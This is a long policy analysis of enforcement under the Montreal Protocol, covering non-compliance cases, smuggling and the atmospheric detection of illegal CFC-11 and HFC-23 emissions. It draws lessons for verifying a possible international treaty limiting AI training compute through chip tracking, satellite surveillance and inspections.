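The parties adopted this list in 1992. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, judged that it had not affected any government's behaviour and never would. For almost thirty years after that, the parties suspended no one's rights under the list.

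The parties first suspended trade with a country over missed limits in November 2025. North Korea had exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and promised to comply by 2023. That year it consumed 57.76 ODP-tonnes instead of the promised 33.20, and produced 24.77 after promising to produce none. It ignored repeated requests for an explanation. The parties had cautioned it three times before the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* suspended all HCFC trade between North Korea and other parties until the country returns to compliance.

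The suspension came six years after the first breach and probably changed little. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non‑Compliance Procedure* (2026), no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021, although a few reported small imports from it in 2025. North Korea makes some of its own HCFCs and says UN Security Council sanctions block the help it needs to stop. The Committee responded by asking the Secretariat to study the sanctions and consider an online workshop.

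Threats to withhold money have worked better, at least on countries that needed it. In the mid-1990s the parties threatened to cut off Mauritania's money from the Multilateral Fund because it had not reported its baseline data, and Mauritania soon complied. Victor also found that questioning could work when compliance was easy. In 1993 the Committee invited nine countries to explain their missing data. Six attended, and five countries submitted their data at the meeting or shortly before it.

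### The compliance record

Reporting used to be poor. In 1995, about half the parties had not yet reported for 1993. By August 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, every party had reported for every year from 1986 to 2023, and all 198 except Armenia had reported for 2024. But fewer parties now report on time. For 2017, 190 of the 197 parties met the September deadline, compared with 170 of 198 for 2024.

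The August 2026 report lists eight cases of excess consumption from 2024 that the parties had not settled in 2025, and eight parties that exceeded a limit in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit after correcting data | Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Sri Lanka, Uganda | none listed |
| Exempted or otherwise permitted | none listed | Japan, Netherlands |
| Unexplained | Cabo Verde, Guinea | Argentina, Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Mali, Mongolia, Samoa |
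| Judgement postponed | Saint Lucia | none listed |

Japan's excess was for laboratories, and the Netherlands had stored an unwanted by-product for later destruction. The unexplained cases vary greatly in size:

| Party and year | Substance | Limit | Reported consumption | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabo Verde, 2024 | HFCs (tonnes of CO2-equivalent) | 38,791 | 108,546 | 180% |
| Guinea, 2024 | HFCs | 1,798,954 | 1,836,016 | 2% |
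| Mali, 2025 | HFCs | 399,935 | 1,571,571 | 293% |
| Mongolia, 2025 | HFCs | 57,309 | 67,925 | 19% |
| Samoa, 2025 | HFCs | 20,557 | 28,660 | 39% |
| Congo, 2025 | HCFCs (ODP-tonnes) | 3.30 | 3.58 | 8% |
| Equatorial Guinea, 2025 | HCFCs | 2.05 | 4.63 | 126% |
| Argentina, 2025 | methyl bromide (ODP-tonnes) | 0 | 19.2 | no limit to compare |

The amounts are small by world standards. The three HFC excesses for 2025 total 1.19 million tonnes, about 0.2 percent of China's 2024 consumption. Mali accounts for nearly all of the excess and has asked for a higher baseline.

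Corrections to reported consumption can be large or very small. Uganda's 2024 figure fell from 94,318 tonnes of CO2-equivalent to 35,728. Eritrea's fell by 21 tonnes, equal to about 15 kilograms of the refrigerant HFC-134a, which put it four tonnes under its limit. Zambia had double-counted chemicals by including both refrigerant mixtures and their components. It checked its corrected figures against import records, and the Committee closed its case in July 2026.

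A breach can also disappear when the baseline rises. The Ozone Secretariat reported in 2025 that Nigeria had used 24.0 million tonnes of HFCs in 2024 against a limit of 15.2 million. The Committee had already recommended new baseline data that would raise the limit to almost 25 million.

These revisions may all be right, but the Secretariat questions a government when its figures exceed a limit and usually doesn't when its figures are too low. Errors that create a false breach are therefore more likely to be discovered than errors that hide a real one.

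Israel deliberately exceeded its HCFC limit in 2024. In November 2023, during the war, an emergency order lifted the country's import limits on HCFCs for defence and medical equipment. Israel consumed 4.33 ODP-tonnes in 2024, compared with a limit of 1.60. The government explained this to the Secretariat on 30 September 2025, almost two years after the order. The order expired in October 2025, and consumption fell to 0.47 ODP-tonnes that year.

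The overall record is still very good. The Ozone Secretariat says the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. That figure uses the treaty's definition of production, which excludes feedstock.

### Licences and matching records

Article 4B requires every party to license imports and exports of controlled substances, including used and recycled ones. A company needs permission for its shipments, so the government can keep the total within the national limit. By July 2026, 167 of the 173 parties that had ratified the Kigali Amendment had reported a licensing system for HFCs. San Marino was five years late and had not answered the Secretariat's letters.

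Licensing also creates two records of each shipment. If one country reports exporting 500 tonnes to another, and the second reports receiving only 300 of them, someone should look for the other 200. They may have arrived after the end of the year, or smugglers may have taken them.

This works only if both governments name their trading partner. In 2024 exporters named the destination for 99 percent of exports by weight, but importers named the source for only 72 percent of imports, leaving about 171,500 tonnes with no named source. The difference is partly because the rules make naming the source voluntary. Importers have improved since 2012, when they named the source for 31 percent.

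Even the available records get little use. The Secretariat offered 71 exporting countries a summary of what importers reported buying from them in 2024, and only 25 asked for it.

### The ban on trade with outsiders

While licensing applies to parties to the treaty, Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) restricts their trade with non-parties. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. They later banned imports of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed outside the treaty could therefore lose both suppliers and customers in the countries that had joined.

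The parties also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113. They decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell how a factory had cleaned a board.

A country outside the treaty can avoid the ban on trade with non-parties if it obeys the treaty's limits and submits data to prove it. The ban therefore pressures countries to comply even if they don't want to join. It applies to each group of chemicals separately, so a country can be a party for CFCs but a non-party for HFCs. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported in November that 22 parties had still not ratified the Kigali Amendment. They can still ratify it before the ban on HFC trade with non-parties begins in 2033.

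The Secretariat detected no trade with non-parties for 2024 or 2025. This is weak evidence that the ban on such trade works, because every UN member state now belongs to the original Protocol and the ban for HFCs has not started. The ban's main effect came earlier, when it gave countries a reason to join.

### Russia's missed deadline

The Protocol's hardest compliance case began in 1995, shortly before the CFC ban for industrialised countries took effect on 1 January 1996. Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland counted as industrialised, but their economies were in upheaval after the end of communism. Led by Russia, they said they would miss the deadline and asked for five more years.

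Five governments had planned to take their request for more time straight to the Meeting of the Parties. The Implementation Committee instead treated it as five governments reporting their own non-compliance and considered each case separately. Bulgaria and Poland seemed likely to comply in 1996. The other three had to submit detailed plans, and the Committee found their early versions inadequate. It refused to change the deadline for them, so they would be in breach until they complied.

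The worst quarrel was over Russia's trade in CFCs. Russia was the only large CFC producer in the former Soviet Union, and it hoped to earn foreign currency by selling recycled CFCs abroad. In December 1995 the parties barred other former Soviet states from re-exporting Russian supplies. The wording left it unclear whether Russia could still sell directly to developing countries. Russia objected anyway, but the meeting adopted the decision "by consensus". Victor expected other countries' import controls to matter more than Russia's own export controls, which were lax.

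The Committee also had influence over money. The three countries were not developing countries, so they could not use the Multilateral Fund, but the Global Environment Facility, another international fund, was willing to pay. The Facility would not approve further projects until the Committee had accepted the countries' plans. The Committee would not approve Russia's plan without its full baseline data, so Russia finally supplied them.

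In 1998 the parties agreed on phase-out dates for Russia and several other former Soviet states. That year the World Bank arranged for ten donor countries to help pay for closing Russia's seven CFC and halon factories. The closures cost less than $30 million. Russia stopped making CFCs in December 2000, almost five years after the deadline, and the parties recorded its return to compliance in 2002.

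Russia therefore got roughly the five years it had asked for, although the parties never formally granted them. The procedure kept Russia in the treaty and gave donors someone to consult before they paid, but it did not make Russia comply quickly. The economic slump probably also helped by reducing demand for refrigerators and other products that used CFCs.

### Smuggled CFCs and HFCs

The phase-out made smuggling profitable, especially in the United States, where by 1995 a smuggler could avoid a CFC tax of nearly $12 a kilogram. Developing countries and Russia were still making CFCs, so supplies were easy to find. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, or declared that shipments were only passing through to another country. Customs officials in Miami ranked CFCs second only to illegal drugs among smuggled goods by value.

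Common estimates put CFC smuggling into the United States at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, or 13 to 26 percent of the country's legal limit in 1995. These estimates could be far off, because they came largely from industry and relied on indirect evidence, such as CFCs staying cheap and plentiful when they should have been scarce.

HFC smuggling grew in Europe after the EU cut its quota sharply in 2018. The Environmental Investigation Agency compared customs data with companies' reports to the EU's quota registry. It estimated that HFCs equivalent to 16.3 million tonnes of CO2 had entered outside the quota that year, or about 16 percent of the legal amount. Chemical manufacturers compared Chinese export figures with European import figures and suggested that the share could be as high as a third. Their figure is best treated as an upper limit, because mistakes in customs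 codes and goods in transit can also make export and import figures differ.

There is no official total to compare with these estimates. In its guide to reporting, the Ozone Secretariat asks governments to report illegal trade "when cases occur", so the treaty's records cover only detected cases.

Smuggling also distorts the consumption figures. Suppose a factory legally makes 1,000 tonnes of an HFC and exports all of it, and smugglers bring it into a country whose government never records it. The exporting country subtracts 1,000 tonnes from its consumption, but the importing country adds nothing, so the gas is counted only in the exporting country's production. This is a good reason to limit both production and consumption, although production figures also miss the gas if the factory is secret.

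Governments know about these weaknesses but have not agreed on what to do. In November 2025 the parties discussed strengthening the treaty's institutions but postponed the subject, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A year later in Kigali they negotiated over licensing, data reporting, information exchange and illegal trade. They could not agree even on voluntary extra tools, and will try again in 2027.

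### Compute breaches and a yearly procedure

The Protocol's timetable would be far too slow for a serious breach of a compute budget. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of full speed can complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. If a country began such a run in January, its data for that year would be due 21 months later, and the Meeting of the Parties could discuss it in the 22nd month. If the leading AI supercomputers kept growing as they did between 2019 and 2025, they would by then be more than five times as powerful as when the run began.

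A country that exceeds its refrigerant limit can make up for it with deeper cuts the next year, but later cuts in compute would not undo a model that has already been trained. Even if the government agreed to delete the model, inspectors could hardly be sure that they had found every copy.

Some of the procedure would still be useful. Governments would make many of the same mistakes with chips as with refrigerants, such as counting a server and then counting the chips inside it again. They would sometimes report late, and they would argue over whether a job was training or inference. A small committee that asks questions and offers help is well suited to such cases, because governments would be less willing to admit errors if every error led to punishment.

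A large forbidden run needs a separate and much faster procedure. Developers would have to get approval before starting, and data centres would have to send their records at least weekly. Inspectors would also need the power to pause any suspicious run, declared or not, without waiting for a meeting.

Pausing chips because of a false alarm would be expensive but bearable. At $2 an hour for each chip, pausing 10,000 H100s for a week would cost about $3.4 million. A treaty could require that the owner be compensated if inspectors found nothing wrong. It would be harder to persuade governments to let foreign inspectors stop work in a military data centre.

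Israel's emergency order is a warning for compute budgets because a government at war put its own needs above a treaty limit and explained itself almost two years later. The breach did very little damage because it involved less than three extra tonnes. A government at war would have a much stronger reason to break a limit on AI, and pausing its computers would require either its cooperation or control over something it needed.

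Money is unlikely to secure compliance with a compute treaty. The threat of losing aid worked on Mauritania, and aid helped close Russia's factories, but the United States and China do not need a fund to pay for their data centres. The treaty would probably have to rely on controlling access to chips.

### Denying chips to non-parties

A ban on selling chips to outsiders could be stronger in one respect than the ban on CFC trade, because many chemical companies knew how to make CFCs but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, and it depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A country without its own chip industry could not easily replace these suppliers.

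The ban would take time to have an effect because chips already in a country would keep working. Denying chips would therefore be a good way to persuade countries to join before they built large data centres, but it would do little to stop a training run that had already begun.

Trade restrictions would fail unless the main suppliers took part. If the United States, Taiwan or the Netherlands stayed out, the members would have much less to withhold. Taiwan is an awkward case because most governments do not recognise it as a state, and it is not a party to the Montreal Protocol. Negotiators could borrow the Protocol's exception for non-parties that obey the limits and supply data, to bring in Taiwan's factories without settling its status.

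The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties encouraged countries to join because joining ended the ban. American export controls already deny China many advanced chips, and China cannot regain access by accepting a limit on training. If a treaty left those controls in place, a ban on sales to non-parties would give China little additional reason to join. If the treaty lifted them, the United States would have to give up an advantage it has worked hard to keep. A compromise might let members buy a fixed number of chips for data centres under inspection, but both governments would have to believe the inspections worked.

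The ban would have to cover rented chips as well, or outsiders could train models in members' data centres. Finished models would be harder to restrict, because a customs officer could not tell by inspecting a model which chips had been used to train it, just as an officer could not tell whether a circuit board had been cleaned with CFCs. Members could refuse to buy AI services from companies in non-party countries, but they could not prevent those countries from using the models at home.

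Chip smugglers would also need to move much less material than CFC smugglers. Ten thousand tonnes of CFCs would fill more than 700,000 of the small cylinders that refrigerant dealers commonly use. Eighty H100s, which fit in ten servers, can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at 40 percent of full speed. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year.

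Chips have one advantage for customs officers, since manufacturers can give each one a serial number. A treaty could require the exporter and the importer to record the same numbers, and inspectors could later check that the chips were still where their owners said. The treaty would also have to require importers to name the source of each shipment from the start. If this were optional, as it is under the Protocol, a missing batch of chips might be mistaken for an incomplete form.

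## Detecting production that was never reported

Enforcement based on governments' own figures cannot catch a factory that a government doesn't know about or chooses not to report. CFC production can be checked independently because the gas leaks into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. In 2018 scientists used such measurements to show that someone was making thousands of tonnes of CFC-11, a gas once commonly used to blow insulating foam, years after the worldwide ban.

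### The slowdown of 2013

Reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of it in 2008, so emissions should have continued but fallen a little every year.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used air samples from remote sites to show that global emissions of CFC-11 had unexpectedly risen. Stephen Montzka works at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which has measured these gases for decades. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

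Concentrations can be converted into emissions with a simple sum:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed in the air

CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years on average. The concentration between 2002 and 2012 averaged about 247 parts per trillion, so without new emissions it would have fallen by 247 ÷ 57.5, or 4.3 parts per trillion a year. It fell by 2.1, so emissions must have added the other 2.2. One part per trillion of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24,000 tonnes, which gives

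(4.3 − 2.1) × 24,000 ≈ 53,000 tonnes a year.

Montzka and his colleagues used more detailed models that treat the two hemispheres separately. They estimated that global CFC-11 emissions averaged 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter.

The weak point in this calculation is the gas's lifetime. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* lists both the lifetime and the unknown leak rate of old equipment as limits on any estimate of illegal emissions. If the true lifetime were 52 years, the sum above would give 64,000 tonnes instead of 53,000. But the estimate for the later period would rise by nearly the same amount, so the increase between the two periods would hardly change. Scientists could therefore be more confident that emissions had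 risen than about how large they were.

Montzka and colleagues still had to rule out innocent explanations. Changes in the winds that carry air between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere could have slowed the fall in concentration, and the team concluded that this might account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions. Most industrial emissions come from the northern hemisphere, and the gap in concentration between north and south had grown by 50 percent, which did not happen in simulations with constant emissions.

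Old foam was another possible source. To explain the measurements, the share of the old stock that leaked each year would have had to double in 15 years. Demolishing old buildings might raise the leak rate, but the rise should have come first in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, and American emissions were falling. The remaining explanation was unreported new production.

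Air samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also gave a hint that the CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. Winds carry Asian air there in autumn. Since 2009, samples that were high in one industrial gas from eastern Asia had also been high in others, but they were high in CFC-11 only after 2012.

### From spikes in Korea to a source in China

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which province emissions came from. Two stations were much closer, one at Gosan in South Korea and the other on Hateruma, a Japanese island near Taiwan. Their readings jump when the wind brings air from industrial areas, and scientists quoted by MIT noticed that the CFC-11 spikes at Gosan had grown since 2012.

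A spike can come from a small source nearby or a large one farther away, so researchers need a weather model to interpret it. For each measurement, the model traces the air backwards and calculates how much a given emission in each region would have raised the reading. Suppose there are only two regions, A and B, and the effects of 1,000 tonnes a year are as follows:

| | Effect of 1,000 tonnes a year from A | Effect of 1,000 tonnes a year from B | Measured spike |
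|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.5 parts per trillion | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Tuesday | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The only emissions that fit both days are 8,000 tonnes a year from A and 2,000 from B. If the wind had come from the same direction on both days, the two equations would have been nearly identical and many pairs would have fitted, so researchers need years of readings in varied weather. Because real models have errors and there are far more than two regions, researchers start with a rough guess at each region's emissions and adjust it only as far as the measurements justify.

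Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues published the results in 2019, after four modelling groups in Britain, Switzerland and the United States had each analysed the data. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers estimated that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. That increase, most of it from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

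Nobody has located the rest. It may also have come from eastern China, because the uncertainties are large, but it could have come from a region without a suitable station. Those regions included most of Africa, South America, the Middle East, Russia and Central Asia, and the existing stations gave little information about India or western China.

CFC-11 emissions don't prove that the gas was made where it escaped, since foam makers could have imported it. But factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce some CFC-12 along with it, and both of these other chemicals can leak from the plant. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* recounts that emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were also unusually high, which suggests that at least some of the production was there.

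### The foam factories

The air measurements could not identify the industry responsible. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, the group began its own investigation in China as soon as Montzka's paper appeared, and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 to make insulating foam. When asked, eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted that they used it, mainly because it was cheap and worked well.

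Chinese authorities inspected foam makers, and The Conversation reported in 2019 that they had found and closed some illegal production plants. Emissions from eastern China soon dropped. Scientists reported in 2021 that the region had emitted 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, which was 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014 to 2017 and no more than before the rise. Global emissions also fell.

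Exposure probably helped stop the cheating, but illegal production may already have been declining in 2017, before Montzka's paper came out. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from the region had started to fall one or two years before those of CFC-11. Local enforcement or a change in prices could have started the decline in production.

Emissions began to rise in 2013, but the public did not learn of the problem until the paper appeared about five years later, in May 2018. It took another year to find where much of the increase came from. Montzka had presented the slowdown in CFC-11's decline at a conference in 2016, but ruling out weather as the cause took time. Production could have started before 2013, because foam traps most of the gas at first. By 2019 eastern China may have had up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in buildings and equipment than before the illegal production,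 and this will leak for decades.

*Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* nonetheless describes the quick detection as an important scientific success. That is fair for the ozone layer, because the extra emissions ended before they could delay its recovery by much. But at their recent rate of growth, the leading AI supercomputers would become about 100 times as powerful in five years.

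### The missing HFC-23

A larger discrepancy is still unexplained. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as an unwanted by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. The Kigali Amendment requires its parties to destroy this by-product "to the extent practicable", and they report how much escapes. TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), which the technical panel prepared for the November meeting, compares those reports with the air measurements for 2024:

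| HFC-23 in 2024 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Formed in chemical plants, as reported | 23,809 |
| Released from those plants, as reported | 1,003 |
| Released from other known sources, estimated | 500–2,500 |
| **Expected emissions** | **1,500–3,500** |
| **Emissions inferred from the air** | **14,000 ± 1,000** |

According to the reported figures, the plants kept about 96 percent of their HFC-23 out of the air. If all of the roughly 10,000 tonnes of unaccounted-for gas came from them, the true share would be about half. That much HFC-23 has the same warming effect as nearly 150 million tonnes of CO2, which is more than 100 times the unexplained excess HFC consumption that parties reported for 2025.

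*Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) shows that reported and observed emissions of HFC-23 agreed to within about 700 tonnes a year on average for two decades. During part of that period, a UN climate programme paid for the destruction of HFC-23 in developing countries and verified it. A gap opened in 2015 and reached about 15,000 tonnes within five years. Over the same years, a few developing countries reported a huge increase in the amount they destroyed or used as feedstock. The timing suggests that they may have destroyed less than they reported. Scientists may instead have missed or underestimated another source, but the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel has looked for one repeatedly and found nothing large enough.

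Measurements from stations near China explain part of the gap. The science panel estimated 5,600 ± 700 tonnes for eastern China in 2023, while the government reported about 900 for the whole country. The difference makes up 40 ± 10 percent of the global gap. South Korea, North Korea and western Japan together account for at most 3 percent, and north-western Europe for less than 2 percent.

The regional estimates add up to only 6,100 of the 14,200 tonnes released that year. The panel had no recent estimates from air measurements for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States, but these five countries reported only 7 percent of the world's HFC-23 by-product, or about 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had released all of it, most of the missing 8,100 tonnes would remain unexplained. The rest could be coming from parts of China that the stations cannot measure, or from plants that form more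 HFC-23 than their governments report. TEAP now questions whether the official data are complete.

The parties have responded mildly, and no country has to explain the gap that opened eleven years ago. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin listed the discrepancies among the more contentious subjects of the November 2025 meeting. A year later in Kigali, the parties encouraged governments to voluntarily share emission estimates based on air measurements and asked the science panel for more analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

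More stations would help. The parties had allocated $400,000 for early work on possible sites, according to NRDC, an American environmental group. UNEP records that by November 2025 experts were assessing locations and refining the costs. But the Kigali meeting ended without a decision on new stations. Delegates discussed money, data sharing and liability, and could not agree on matters such as the operating arrangements for host countries. A government may well hesitate to host an instrument that could produce evidence against itself or a neighbour. The stations that exposed the CFC-11 cheating already existed, and nobody had needed China's permission to run them.

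### What a training run leaves behind

CFC-11 stays in the air, so a scientist who misses a release one year can still detect it the next. The world's training runs leave no such cumulative record in the environment. A data centre uses electricity and gives off heat only while it is working. The lasting product is the model, a file that its owner can keep secret. If the owner releases it, outsiders can test its abilities, but those are a poor guide to the compute used to train it because training methods differ and keep improving.

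A treaty would have to build its estimate up from the hardware instead. Koopmanschap and Barten split the work into three tasks:

- following new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared
- checking that the chips in monitored data centres obey the rules

They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. The other two tasks would become more expensive, but they think both could still be done.

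### Chip production records

The best substitute for air measurements is probably the chip industry's records, because the industry depends on so few companies. TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need.

Memory could serve as a check on reported chip production, as carbon tetrachloride did for CFC-11. An H100 contains five working memory stacks. If memory makers sold ten million stacks for H100s and the reported output was 1.9 million chips, enough memory for another 100,000 chips would be unaccounted for. Some stacks are ruined in assembly, so inspectors would need to know the normal losses. Still, a cheat would have to falsify the books of at least two companies, possibly in different countries.

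Production records are less useful for chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten describe data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

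Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show which buildings they are in. The facilities that Epoch AI had identified held only 15 percent of the chips, or about 3 million, partly because it looked only for very large sites. Governments could find many more from permits, sales records and interviews. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. If each matched an H100 and ran at 40 percent of full speed, they could perform 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, about an eighth of the example world training budget of 10²⁹ FLOP.

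Declaring existing chips when the treaty begins would reduce the number outside the system. But any chips that the first inventory missed would stay outside it until they wore out, no matter how well inspectors tracked new ones.

### Satellites and electricity meters

A government can use satellites, like the Korean and Japanese stations, without asking the country it suspects. Satellites show buildings, and a data centre is recognisable mostly by its cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of three sizes of facility with the computing each facility could do in a year at 40 percent of full speed.

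| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual on so small a building | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one test, in which software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners of those data centres were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they can't rule out 100,000, though that would be difficult.

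Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike offices, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many factories. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some using up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, and its records might not show a data centre that has its own generators.

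How much this matters depends on the kind of limit. The smallest facility in the table could complete one run a year at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so enforcing a ban on such runs requires inspectors who can find a single container. Exceeding a world budget of 10²⁹ FLOP by 10 percent would take about 800 hidden sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each. Buying those 800,000 chips and hiring people to run them would be much harder to keep secret.

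People may be the best detectors of unreported production. The foam makers told investigators what they were using, and technicians, chip dealers and builders could likewise report a hidden data centre. Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers. But a small site employs few people who could report it, and in some countries no law could protect an employee who told foreigners about a military project.

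### Checking how the chips are used

Finding CFC-11 was nearly enough to prove a violation, because there was hardly any lawful reason to make it. Finding 10 million chips is much weaker evidence that a training budget was exceeded, because inspectors also need to know how much of the chips' work was training rather than inference. Satellite images and monthly electricity bills cannot show this.

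Inspectors would therefore have to work inside the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a combination of cameras, power and network measurements, devices in the chips and repeat runs of declared work. If doubts remain, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient, but they do not analyse the legal and political obstacles, including how the United States and China would check each other.

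Spot checks could keep the work manageable. Suppose inspectors choose n chip-hours at random from a country's records and can always tell when a description is false. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2 percent of the chip-hours are really undeclared training, 200 random checks have a 98 percent chance of exposing the fraud. But in the earlier example of a country with 13 million H100-equivalents, inspectors would need nearly 500,000 random checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP, unless other evidence told them where to look.

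Random checks also cover only the chips that inspectors know about, so they are no help with a hidden data centre.

As with HFC-23, a compute treaty would probably have two totals, one from chip production and one from national declarations, and they would never match exactly. The HFC-23 case suggests that negotiators should agree in advance how large a gap is acceptable and what happens when it is larger, such as compulsory inspections in the countries that received the missing chips. Otherwise, the parties could spend a decade asking for further analysis.

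## Why states accepted the quotas, and whether they would for compute

Inspectors can enforce only limits that governments have accepted. Nearly every government accepted the limits in the Montreal Protocol, and CFC production for ordinary uses then fell almost to zero. But some economists think the early cuts would have happened without a treaty. If they are right, those cuts are weak evidence that a quota can make a country act against its wishes.

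### Cuts that countries might have made anyway

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, treated ozone protection as a public good, which benefits every country whether or not it helps to pay. They asked whether the CFC cuts of the late 1980s looked like cooperation or like what economists call Nash behaviour, in which each government does what is best for itself given what the others are doing.

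In the simplest version of the theory, countries have the same tastes and face the same costs. They all share one ozone layer, so every country that contributes ends up with the same amount, c, to spend on everything else:

contribution = national income − c

If the income threshold c is 100, a country with an income below 100 contributes nothing, one with an income of 150 contributes 50, and one with an income of 300 contributes 200. Among self-interested contributors, cuts should therefore rise linearly with income above the threshold.

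Countries differ in how much they want to protect the ozone layer, so Murdoch and Sandler allowed for these differences in taste. They found the nearly straight line that the theory predicts. An earlier version of the work, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), found that income and two measures of taste explained most of the variation in cuts. It suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

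Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, pointed out that most of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the record. Such estimates can create the pattern that the theory predicts. For instance, if a statistician divides a region's total among its countries in proportion to income, a country with twice the income will seem to have cut twice as much. Wagner found that the estimates overstated the cuts. When he repeated the analysis with figures that governments had reported to the UN, the straight-line relationship between income and cuts disappeared.

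Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had relied on the estimates, which came from the World Resources Institute, a research group. That makes it reasonable to use the figures as a guide to what governments believed about each other. But it doesn't make them accurate measures of how much each country cut, which the study set out to explain.

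The result also can't show what governments would have done if no treaty had been expected. They were negotiating and ratifying one in the late 1980s, so companies may already have been preparing for its limits. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) notes that the prospect of an agreement gives countries a reason to change their production even before talks begin.

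*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) estimates that without the Protocol, world CFC production would have tripled over fifty years, growing about 2.2 percent a year. The estimate projects forward a pattern in data from about 30 countries for 1976 to 1988, in which production rose with income per person until income reached about $16,000 in 1986 dollars, and then fell.

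That is probably too high, because it assumes governments would have kept behaving much as they did before they knew how bad the ozone loss was. Still, China, whose use of ozone-depleting substances was growing by more than 12 percent a year, is unlikely to have stopped making CFCs by 2007 without the treaty's limits and money. Self-interest may explain much of the first cuts in rich countries, but it explains the worldwide phase-out poorly.

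### What the United States expected to gain

The American government had good reasons to want a treaty. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reproduces estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made at the time, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | United States cuts alone | All parties comply |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
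| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

Most of the benefits came from better health. The agency projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody limited CFCs, and about 200,000 if the world cut CFCs by half.

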